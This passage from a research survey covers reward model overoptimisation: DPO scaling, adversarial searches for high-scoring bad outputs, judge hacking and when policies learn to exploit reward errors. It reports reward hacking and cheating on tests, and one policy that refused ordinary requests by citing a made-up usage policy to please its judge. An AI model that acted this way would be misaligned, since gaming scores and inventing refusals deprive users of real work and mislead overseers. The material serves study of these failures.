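Some methods train a policy directly on comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Since that policy's probabilities are proportional to π₀ · e^(r/β), where β is again the penalty strength, the reward can be recovered from them:

r = β · log(π/π₀) + a constant for each prompt

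DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy so that the formula predicts the labellers' choices. It needs no separate reward model, and the policy generates no text during training.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 then judged how often the models' summaries beat the ones in the dataset.

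With all three methods, the win rate again rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Many runs with a weak penalty peaked after only a quarter of the data. These runs had not yet repeated any comparison, so repetition cannot explain the decline. The smallest model's win rate began to fall almost at once, while the largest model's fell little or not at all with IPO. Penalising length changed the curve, but the win rate still rose and then fell, so length was not the only feature the models exploited.

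Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, like their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The gain would run out at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak under the first formula and at 4 times under the quadratic, and there isn't enough data to tell which is right. Each win rate also has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, because it comes from only 256 prompts.

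Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The DPO loss is smallest when A and B have the same implied reward. If the base policy favours neither, a policy that writes each of them half the time achieves this, but so does one that almost always writes C, which no labeller saw, as long as it writes A and B equally often. In a small artificial environment with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences missing from the data.

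This experiment has an advantage over Gao and colleagues' design because people supplied the training labels and a different judge, GPT-4, measured the results. It also shows that overoptimisation can occur without an explicit scorer. But GPT-4's judgements may differ from the labellers', which could explain part of the decline.

### How much a given number of comparisons can buy

A developer might want to know how far to optimise with a given amount of data. Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows like

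√( min{ log M, K } )

Their model treats responses as a long list of items, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developers choose which pairs of responses to compare without knowing the prompt or the rewards, and the policy then selects a relevant response.

If true reward is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, reweighting by e^(t·reward) raises its average by tσ² and produces a KL divergence of t²σ²/2 nats from the original distribution. No other method achieves the same increase with less divergence. A divergence of K nats can therefore raise the average true reward by at most σ√(2K), even with perfect knowledge of the rewards. For example, 2 nats can raise it by at most two standard deviations.

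By symmetry, optimisation of K nats can also lower the average gold score by at most σ√(2K). The best-of-n curve eventually falls in proportion to K, which is faster than this limit allows, so it must become inaccurate at some point if gold scores are roughly normal.

The limit from M comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The policy has no information about the others, so choosing one of them gives an average reward. The best it can hope for is the best of the 2pM, and the highest of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Adding 1 to cover the option of an average response, the full bound is

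gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Aouad and colleagues also show how to get within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound when K and p√M are large. The developers compare every pair among √(2M) responses, which takes about M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. The policy then picks the best of the roughly p√(2M) relevant responses. The factor is about √2 because the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M. Noisy labels don't change the result in the long run, since each response takes part in many comparisons and the noise averages out.

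The ceiling rises slowly with more data because it depends on the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand to a million comparisons doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. The KL divergence worth using also doubles, from about 6.9 to 13.8 nats. This calculation leaves out p. If only 1% of responses are relevant to a prompt, the full bound rises by a factor of 1.8 instead, because a thousand comparisons then cover very few useful responses.

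The theorem puts an upper limit on the true reward but does not predict that it will fall. In the proof, the proxy is the best estimate of each response's reward given the comparisons, so responses that nobody compared score exactly average. Optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward. A neural network, by contrast, may give an unfamiliar response a very high score, and the gold score can fall when the search finds that response.

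Like the theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the model assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent. Real reward models generalise from one response to similar ones, so they could exceed the ceiling.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, sampled 600 responses to each, and used the gold model to pick the better response in each of 300 pairs per prompt. By varying the number of prompts, they trained the proxies on data sets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-n with each trained proxy on 128 new prompts, using up to 8,192 samples, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

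For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The √(log M) line accounted for 98.9% for the middle proxy and 97.2% for the largest. With noisy labels, a third of which disagreed with the gold model's ranking, it accounted for about 95% to 96%. Reweighting the samples by e^(t·score), an idealised form of reinforcement learning, gave similar results.

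The evidence for slow growth is strong, but it is weaker for the square root. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M accounted for 99.0% of the variation, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than the proposed formula. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a straight line in log M accounts for 99.8% of the variation in √(log M). With noise-free labels, the results for the larger proxies favoured the square root by a statistically significant margin. The fitted lines also include a free constant, so measured gains need not grow by the factor of 1.4 that applies to the ceiling. The gold scores were also not quite normally distributed, with a longer tail on the low side for all four prompts that the researchers examined.

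### When the gold model is wrong

The sponge riddle shows a weakness of every experiment of this kind. The right answer is "a sponge", but Gao and colleagues' gold model scored the pothole answer higher, so best-of-30,000 counted as an improvement on best-of-10 although its answer was wrong.

The experiment leaves out the gap between labels and what people want. According to leogao, that gap plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right objective.

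Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, produced an example of a gold model failing. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and they trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. When policies were trained against judges that gave a score directly, every policy's gold score eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. When the judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, the gold score kept rising until the end of training.

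These reasoning judges had solved the problem by the usual standard, but when the researchers read the outputs of one policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, they found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests. It cited a made-up usage policy that forbade the task and added a note praising its own refusal. The researchers found this pattern throughout more than 100 outputs. They tried several times to counter the trick by warning the gold judge about it in its instructions, but failed.

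The trick also worked on another judge, GPT-4.1, which compared answers for the chatbot benchmark Arena-Hard. The policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing part, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The other two policies did worse. Gao and colleagues had considered their own models too weak to manipulate a scorer and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger models.

Sharing the gold judge's reasoning seems to have mattered more than agreeing with its scores. Reasoning judges that had not learned from that reasoning led to the usual fall in gold score. So did a direct judge that used the gold judge's grading criteria, even though it agreed with the gold judge slightly more (89.7, where 100 is perfect) than the best reasoning judge did (89.3). A proxy that imitates the gold model more closely may therefore share its blind spots, and the experiment would then count some outputs as successes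 that a person would judge to be failures.

A gold model can also hide overoptimisation by being too consistent. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) trained policies on three kinds of labels: those from humans, those from a varied pool of simulated judges with added noise, and those from GPT-4 with a single prompt. Win rates rose and then fell with the human labels and the noisy pool, but not with the single GPT-4 judge. Yet that judge agreed with the majority of human labellers 68% of the time, slightly more often than an individual person did. The paper suggests that disagreement among human labellers makes the reward model worse. Gao and colleagues also used labels without noise, so reward models trained on human labels might peak sooner than their experiment suggests.

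Errors in the gold model can exaggerate the problem too. As a policy moves away from ordinary text, the gold model may start to score good but unfamiliar outputs too low. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge agreed with readers' votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories, but this doesn't show how reliable it was on stories from a heavily optimised policy. Researchers also choose the difference in size between the two models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that they make the gold model much larger to imitate preferences too complex for the proxy to capture, but nobody knows what ratio would match real people.

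Most of these experiments also report only average scores. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that averages miss disagreements among the highest-scoring outputs, which have the most influence on training.

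## Direct searches for high-scoring bad outputs

In the gold-model experiments, the proxy scored only text that a policy wrote, so the experiments could reveal a bad optimum only if the policy reached it. Researchers can also search directly for the texts that the reward model scores highest, without using a policy, and then read them.

If the outputs are short enough, a computer can score them all. There are too many longer outputs to score, so the usual search starts from an arbitrary string and improves it by swapping tokens. The reward model's gradient gives a rough estimate of how each swap would change the score. The search tries the most promising swaps, keeps the best and repeats. It may stop at a score well below the maximum, and it may end with a string that no language model would write.

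### How high the scores go

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have the heavy tails that can make a KL penalty fail. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens. They also had a Llama chat model write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, which they scored with the larger reward model.

The small model's scores on random strings and the larger model's scores on the Llama texts were roughly normal, so their tails were light. The larger model's scores on random strings were harder to classify, partly because of an outlier. The results on the Llama texts matter more because no developer would use a base policy that generates random strings.

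To look further into the tail than 16,000 samples can reach, Kwa and colleagues ran a token search on the larger model. The best string scored 2.24, while the Llama texts averaged about −0.33. (The paper prints the average without its minus sign, but the result it gives fits only a negative one.) The string was also extraordinarily improbable. The logarithm of its probability under the Llama model was −1,339.7, or about −10 per token. Suppose a policy wrote this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like the Llama model. Then

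KL ≈ 0.01 · (log 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35 nats

gain in average score = 0.01 · (2.2377 + 0.3329) = 0.0257

This is a very inefficient way to raise the average score. Keeping only the top one in 630,000 of the Llama model's texts would also produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and, if the scores are normal, would raise the average by about 4.8 standard deviations. The low-divergence exploit in the heavy-tail theorem needs outputs whose scores are very large compared with the logarithm of their improbability, but this string gained only 2.6 points at an improbability of 1,340 nats.

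The same figures show that a direct search can find outputs a policy would almost never produce. Kwa and colleagues' token searches took about eight hours on one GPU. Best-of-n would need about 10^582 draws from the Llama model to find the same string.

### Every possible one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary contains about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code.

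The top answers were mostly sensible. A 2-billion-parameter model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest score, 4.6, to "LOVE", and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer, built on Meta's Llama, gave its highest to "freedom". The lowest-scoring answers were more troubling. The first model's were slurs and words for violence, and the second's were mostly fragments of code, but both sets also included ordinary names for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that these names appear disproportionately in the rejected answers of the training data. Optimisation wouldn't lead a policy towards answers that are wrongly scored low, but it could teach the policy to avoid these names.

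The researchers also compared the reward models' rankings with 1.8 million choices made by visitors to a website, who pick which of two items they rank higher from more than 7,000 things, people and ideas. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between two reward models was 0.55, so they put about 78% of pairs in the same order. Between a reward model and the visitors it was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The visitors' choices are a rough standard, since the visitors are not a representative sample and saw pictures as well as words.

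A complete search therefore turned up few answers that were plainly bad. But a single word leaves little room for error, and the question has no objectively wrong answers. The results changed when Christian and colleagues used a token search to find longer answers for the 2-billion-parameter model. With three tokens, the top score for the same question rose from 4.6 to 9.4. The answer was "LIFE" with some formatting marks and a full stop, so punctuation helped to double the score. When they dropped the one-word limit and asked for the best thing ever, the search ended on garbled text that included "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" and scored 9.7. For the worst thing ever, one of the highest-scoring answers contained "This famous response WINS!"

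Where a reward model's maximum lies depends partly on its base model, which the labellers did not influence. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, point out that the "LOVE" and "freedom" models had learned from the same preference data. The difference came from their base models. Llama's own word probabilities already leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma's towards "Love". Across the ten reward models, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked tokens. Two developers who use identical labels but different base models could therefore get reward models with different weak spots.

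### Raising the score of flawed reasoning

What counts as a bad output is clearer in mathematics. A process reward model scores each step of reasoning instead of only the final answer. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) examined three of these models: two from Skywork, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and one from Alibaba's Qwen team, with 7 billion.

The first step was to edit existing solutions. Rewording, padding, trimming or reordering the text lowered the two larger models' scores by 0.04 or less on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Inserting a false assumption should have lowered them a lot, but while the Qwen model's score fell by 0.78 on average, the Skywork model's fell by only 0.15. By this test, neither model was very sensitive to changes in style, but the Skywork model often failed to penalise bad logic.

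Tiwari and colleagues next searched for one token string that would raise the average score of eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. They put the string after the solution for the Skywork models and before it for the Qwen model. They then tried the string on eight flawed solutions to 2025 problems. The table shows the string length that worked best on the 2024 problems.

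| Reward model | 2024, no string | 2024, best string | 2025, no string | 2025, same string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.24 | 0.95 (100 tokens) | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.29 | 0.35 (50 tokens) | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.66 | 0.44 (100 tokens) | 0.29 | 0.25 |

With the smallest model, strings made up mostly of formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" raised the scores of wrong solutions almost to the maximum, and the best string worked nearly as well on problems it had not been fitted to. A single token raised the score only to 0.29.

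Tiwari and colleagues attribute the larger Skywork model's resistance to its size, and the Qwen model's to how it combines step scores. The Skywork models use the score of the last step, while the Qwen model uses the lowest score. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8. The Skywork rule gives 0.8 and the Qwen rule gives 0.2. Adding a closing line that scores 0.95 raises the Skywork result to 0.95 but leaves the Qwen result at 0.2. To raise the Qwen result, the added text has to change how the model scores the flawed step.

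The evidence for resistance is weak, though. Every string the search found for the Qwen model scored worse on the 2024 problems than adding nothing, so the search may have been poor. Eight solutions is also a very small sample. With no added text, the Qwen model's average was 0.66 on one set and 0.29 on the other, a larger gap than any effect the search had on either 7-billion-parameter model.

### How broad the peaks are

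A high-scoring string is easier to reach by small steps if the strings around it also score well. Tiwari and colleagues tried to measure this by perturbing each optimised string and calculating the volume under the reward surface around it, which they call the basin volume. They did the same for random strings.

| Reward model | Optimised, 1 token | Random, 1 token | Optimised, 100 tokens | Random, 100 tokens |
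|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.50 | 0.69 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 7B | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.57 | 0.42 |

At 100 tokens, the optimised strings had 2.2 times the volume of random ones for the small Skywork model, 1.4 times for the larger one and 3.7 times for the Qwen model. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that bad optima sit on wide peaks, where scores stay high after small changes to the string. This is plausible for the small Skywork model, where the string at the centre scored 0.95.

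The evidence is much less convincing for the Qwen model, which had the largest volume but whose optimised string scored only 0.44. Volume combines height and width, so a broad, mediocre plateau can have more volume than a tall, narrow peak. Most of Qwen's ratio of optimised to random volume also comes from a drop in the random volume, which fell by 70% between 1 and 100 tokens while the optimised volume hardly changed. Even a wide peak might be out of a policy's reach, because the measurement covers only the area around the string and not the route to it from ordinary solutions.

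### Training a policy against the same models

Tiwari and colleagues tested whether ordinary training would find such weaknesses by training a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on the 2024 problems, using only a process reward model's scores. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each question and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

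Against the small Skywork model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but the share of correct answers never exceeded about 4%. Against the Qwen model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mistake, so the lowest step score was as high as it could be.

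The token search had missed this bad optimum because it could only add to the flawed solution, whereas the policy could leave the solution out. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is safe, since it covers only the kind of output the researchers thought to try.

Tiwari and colleagues also tried to find out what the policy had learned from the Skywork model by rewording the policy's solutions to the 2025 problems while keeping the mathematics the same. The average score was 0.246 for the base policy, 0.641 for the trained policy and 0.472 for the reworded solutions. Training had added 0.395, of which rewording removed 0.169, or 43%. They attribute that 43% to style and the rest to content.

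The 43% figure calls for some caution because this run used the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, which may be more sensitive to wording in general. The earlier finding that rewording has little effect was for the 7-billion-parameter model. Rewording the base policy's solutions as well would have settled this, but the paper reports no such check. The remaining 57% doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero.

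The small policy was also a poor choice for measuring harm. Its accuracy was 3% to 4% on an exam with 30 problems a year, or about one correct answer, so it had almost no true reward to lose and probably little chance of gaining any. The runs show that training can reach a perfect score with an empty answer, but they don't show how a policy that could solve many of the problems would behave, since its correct solutions would also earn high scores.

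Empty answers were a problem for more than one reward model. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, saw a training run collapse in much the same way with a different kind of scorer, a general language model that compared each answer with a reference solution and replied yes or no. They then tested ten empty answers, including single punctuation marks and stock opening phrases, on twelve judges and five sets of questions.

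Averaged over all the empty answers and questions, Llama 3 70B accepted 81% of the answers as correct, Qwen2.5 72B 67%, GPT-4o 15%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12% and o1 6%. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted only 13%, far less than the larger model in the same family. Measuring agreement with people on ordinary answers did not reveal the problem. Agreement (where 1 is perfect) was 0.88 for the large Qwen model and 0.91 for a specialised judge that accepted only about 1% of the empty answers. The agreement test used a language model's genuine attempts to answer, which would seldom consist of a single colon.

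### How often an ordinary policy writes them

Fluent answers can be bad and still score highly. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, searched for harmful or unhelpful answers that scored above good ones. They kept the text fluent by having a language model propose each next word and using the reward model's score to help choose among the most likely suggestions. This search found such answers, as did random edits and prompts written with known biases in mind, which suggests that they are not hard to find. But the language model used in the search had been trained on reversed preference labels, so its training already favoured bad answers.

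*RewardExplainer* (2026) used only 50 pairs of scored answers to identify six preferences that a policy might exploit in a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

The best evidence on how these searches relate to ordinary training comes from *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025). They trained a policy to search for answers that a target reward model scored above the base policy's average but a second reward model scored very low. For comparison, they trained an ordinary policy against the target for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, which took it well into overoptimisation.

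In a set-up with a gold model, a success was an answer that the target ranked above another and the gold model ranked below it. On 128 training prompts, the searching policy succeeded on 99% and the overoptimised policy on 8%. Under a stricter definition, the answer had to score above average with the target and about two standard deviations below average with the gold model, and the figures fell to 93% and 3%. Clearly bad answers with good scores therefore existed for almost every prompt, but the policy that was simply optimised for the score rarely wrote one. Most of its answers were decent, with small quirks such as too much formatting.

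Bukharin and colleagues repeated the comparison on three leading reward models, this time with people as judges and 50 examples for each method.

| Target reward model | Searching policy | Overoptimised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 18% |

Larger models were not free of these errors either. The smallest model gave high scores to answers that repeated the question, the mid-sized one to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to answers without punctuation. The attacks hardly transferred from one model to another, as one would expect if the location of the errors depends on the base model and the details of training.

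A 99% success rate therefore measures how easily a purpose-built search finds bad outputs, but is weak evidence of their share of an ordinary policy's high-scoring outputs. The second column is closer to that share but doesn't estimate it, because it depends on how long the ordinary policy trained and omits answers that got worse without becoming worse than their comparison answer. Answers in both columns also only had to score above their comparison, so their scores may be far below the highest available.

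Following a reward model's gradient doesn't have to produce bad text. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) used gradients to steer a diffusion language model, which gradually fills in a whole text instead of writing it from left to right. The language model's predictions kept the search close to text it would normally write. The method outperformed best-of-n on every benchmark and improved on an earlier gradient method by about a third, as measured by the reward model. A separate judge's average score also rose, but only from 4.19 to 4.22 on one benchmark and from 4.01 to 4.06 on another.

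## Experiments that vary the search method and the strength of the optimiser

Bukharin and colleagues' purpose-built search found a clearly bad answer that scored well for almost every prompt, while a policy strongly optimised against the same reward model rarely wrote one. Whether a bad optimum does harm therefore depends on the optimiser's search method, strength and starting point.

Best-of-n can only find outputs that the base policy produces reasonably often, while a token search can reach almost any string. Reinforcement learning is in between, because it can move far from the base policy but only by reinforcing what it samples. If a run scores 64 answers per step, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per answer appears about once in 15,600 steps.

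Developers can also search over prompts without changing the model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised the pass rate on one of a judge's checks from 23% to 80% by using vocabulary that the judge rewarded. The system's task was to identify defects, and its precision at that did not change.

### One search, two different errors

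The same paper works through an example with five possible outputs and two flawed proxies.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one. The base policy's average true reward is 0.31. Under proxy A, best-of-8 raises it to 0.68, the highest value for any n, but best-of-64 gives 0.35 and best-of-1,000 gives 0.10. Under proxy B, best-of-8 lowers it to 0.003, so the best n for proxy A is close to the worst for proxy B.

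Reweighting the outputs by e^(λ·score), an idealised form of reinforcement learning, gives similar results. Under proxy A, the true reward rises to 0.67, then falls to 0.40 by λ = 20. The paper also includes a restricted search, which represents a limited change of prompt and can shift probability only along one fixed direction. With this search, the true reward ends at 0.60 under proxy A, because the search cannot concentrate probability on output e, but at 0.04 under proxy B. A weak search therefore gives some protection against errors in rare outputs, but none against an error in what the base policy writes half the time.

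### Sudden falls with hand-written proxies

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of whether stronger optimisers do more harm. They used four simulated environments: motorway traffic, a pandemic response, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards by hand, so none of the errors came from a learned reward model. Their main measure of strength was the number of parameters in the agent's networks, which they varied by two to four orders of magnitude. In some environments they also varied training time, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations.

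Larger networks ended with a lower true reward on five of the nine proxies, and on four of those the fall was sudden. One of the sudden falls came from the blocked on-ramp also seen in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation. Small networks merged the car they controlled onto the motorway, but networks above a certain size stopped it on the ramp. Pan and colleagues call such jumps phase transitions and warn that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller agents.

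Some of the losses depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the pandemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They scored worse on the true reward because it included the political cost of acting before the public could see an outbreak. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and the true reward measured the patient's expected cost.

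The other four proxies showed no harm from larger networks. One rewarded a Riverraid pilot for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Pilots with larger networks flew better, survived longer and so scored more. The effect also depended on how the optimiser was strengthened. With another Riverraid proxy, which penalised jerky movement too little, larger networks did no harm, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

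The researchers built the flaws into the proxies, so five out of nine does not estimate how often proxies fail. But the flaws were not crude, since in most of the cases they checked, the proxy and the true reward stayed positively correlated even on the trained agents' behaviour.

### Larger policies against learned scorers

Gao and colleagues found that policy size made little difference to when the gold score peaked. Later experiments with newer models gave mixed results.

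Raychev and colleagues trained story-writing policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against two 4-billion-parameter judges that had learned from the same gold labels. When the judge chose the better story directly, larger policies reached higher gold ratings. When the judge reasoned first, the largest policy still reached the highest gold rating, but its rating began to fall after about step 130, compared with about step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy. The two smallest policies were still near their peaks when the runs ended at around step 460.

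They also varied the strength of the penalty for leaving the base policy, using a direct judge. Within the range tested, a weaker penalty, which allows harder optimisation, led to higher ratings from the gold judge. The peak gold rating was 1,122 with the weakest penalty and 357 with the strongest. But the gold ratings did not fully capture repetitiveness. In one of the direct-judge runs, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak opened with the same line.

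*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured how much of a policy's apparent progress was false. At each checkpoint, it calculated the share of grading criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three judges on a stronger panel rejected. With a weak training judge on medical questions, this share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for all three policy sizes (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters). With a stronger training judge and the smallest policy, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

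In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) varied the policy and the judge separately. The task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. The judges were general language models that were given the problem and the solution but not the right answer, and the reward came from how strongly they favoured "Yes" when asked if the solution was correct. The table covers the four judges that were used with both policies. The smaller policy started at 33% accuracy and the larger at 61%. The last two columns give the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted late in training, using a threshold at which it accepted 80% of right answers at the start.

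| Judge | Accuracy at step 150, 0.5B policy | Accuracy at step 150, 1.5B policy | Wrong answers passed, 0.5B | Wrong answers passed, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 9% | 43% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama 3B | 11% | 44% | 91% | 91% |
| Qwen 3B | 25% | 59% | 86% | 78% |
| Qwen 7B | 33% | 61% | 47% | 54% |

For a given policy, the choice of judge determines whether accuracy collapses or holds. Policy size has no consistent effect on the share of wrong answers that pass. Judge size matters, but it is not the only factor. Against the smaller policy, a Llama judge with 8 billion parameters passed 76% of wrong answers and an OLMo judge with 7 billion passed 89%, both far more than the Qwen judge of similar size.

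None of the judges produced a reliable gain in accuracy. When Wang replaced the judge with the known answers, the larger policy gained about 5 percentage points and the smaller one showed no clear gain. The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with a slip, such as one that correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 pictures but then added them up to 31 instead of 41.

Some researchers expect less damage the further the judge's ability exceeds the policy's. Wang tested this with two pairs of runs chosen in advance, and both showed the opposite. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a bigger lead over the small policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one, yet the small policy began exploiting its judge 3.5 times sooner. The experiment covered twelve combinations of policy and judge, which are too few to rule the idea out. Only one combination had a judge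 smaller than the policy, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a policy is much more capable than its judge.

A policy that reasons before it answers might also count as a stronger optimiser. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) found that reward hacking was a problem for policies with and without such reasoning, and that subtle faults like engagement bait increased during training.

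### Finding an error before exploiting it

A policy can't exploit an error it never encounters. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this by planting known errors in a judge. They added a fixed bonus to the score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular layout. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on instruction following and on medical questions, with one feature per run.

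The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. Wang and colleagues suggest that it never did in the other two because blessings in ordinary instruction following, and the special layout in medical answers, were too rare for the policy to discover in the time available.

Exploitation tended to begin earlier in runs where the feature was more strongly associated with good answers. The researchers measured this association over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, as the ratio of the feature's odds of appearing in good answers to its odds of appearing in poor ones. The ratio was 0.53 and 0.57 in the two slowest runs. In the two runs where it exceeded 1, exploitation began at steps 68 and 116. Across the six runs, the rank correlation between the ratio and the onset step was −0.83. A plausible reason is that training reinforces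 whatever appears in good answers, so a feature that often appears in them becomes more common before the bonus has had much effect.

Once a policy had found the bonus, the feature usually became at least 40% more frequent within 100 steps. The layout was the exception. The policy could produce it only 66% of the time even when told to, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The clearest evidence on the effect of the starting policy comes from rewards based on tests instead of learned scorers. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on about 15,600 examples, of which 1.2% (fewer than 200) showed cheating, models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning. But most learned to within 100 steps, and two reached rates of 80% to 90%. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, stayed near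 zero throughout. A difference too small to notice in the starting policy's behaviour can therefore determine whether a model learns to cheat during training.

But how often a policy cheats at the start is a poor guide to how soon it will cheat in half its answers. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems with flawed tests, and some policies that cheated more at the start took longer to reach that point. The learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers sampled per problem all affected the timing. Reordering the same problems could nearly double the time taken. Sampling more answers shortened it, as one would expect if the policy has to find the flaw by chance first. The timing also varied by chance between runs of the same recipe. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to predict the median onset in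 five more, they were off by 24% on average.

The exploits a policy can find also depend on the answer format that developers allow. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained policies against a model that scored mathematical reasoning step by step. When the format was unrestricted, the policy added a different, already solved problem to the end of its answer. The reward model gave that problem a perfect score, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. This exploit required a format that allowed more than one final answer. When the scores of individual steps counted, policies split simple operations into many trivially correct steps. Similarly, Tiwari and colleagues' token search had missed an empty answer because it could only add text.

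### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

Even when a policy samples a behaviour, training reinforces it slowly if the scores barely separate it from the alternatives. Take a policy with two possible outputs, where the higher-scoring one has probability p and leads by Δ. If training follows the exact gradient of the average score with respect to the outputs' log-weights, p grows at the rate

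2Δ · p² · (1 − p)²

If the output starts with a small probability p, it takes a time of about 1/(2Δp) to become common. Making p 100 times smaller makes this time 100 times longer, and halving the lead Δ doubles it.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, generalise this with a quantity they call reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own outputs for a prompt. In the example it is Δ²p(1 − p). They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

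(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The bound holds for both the true reward and the proxy, however accurate the reward model is. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can rank every pair correctly and still space the scores so closely that reinforcement learning makes little progress. Best-of-n also uses only the order, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

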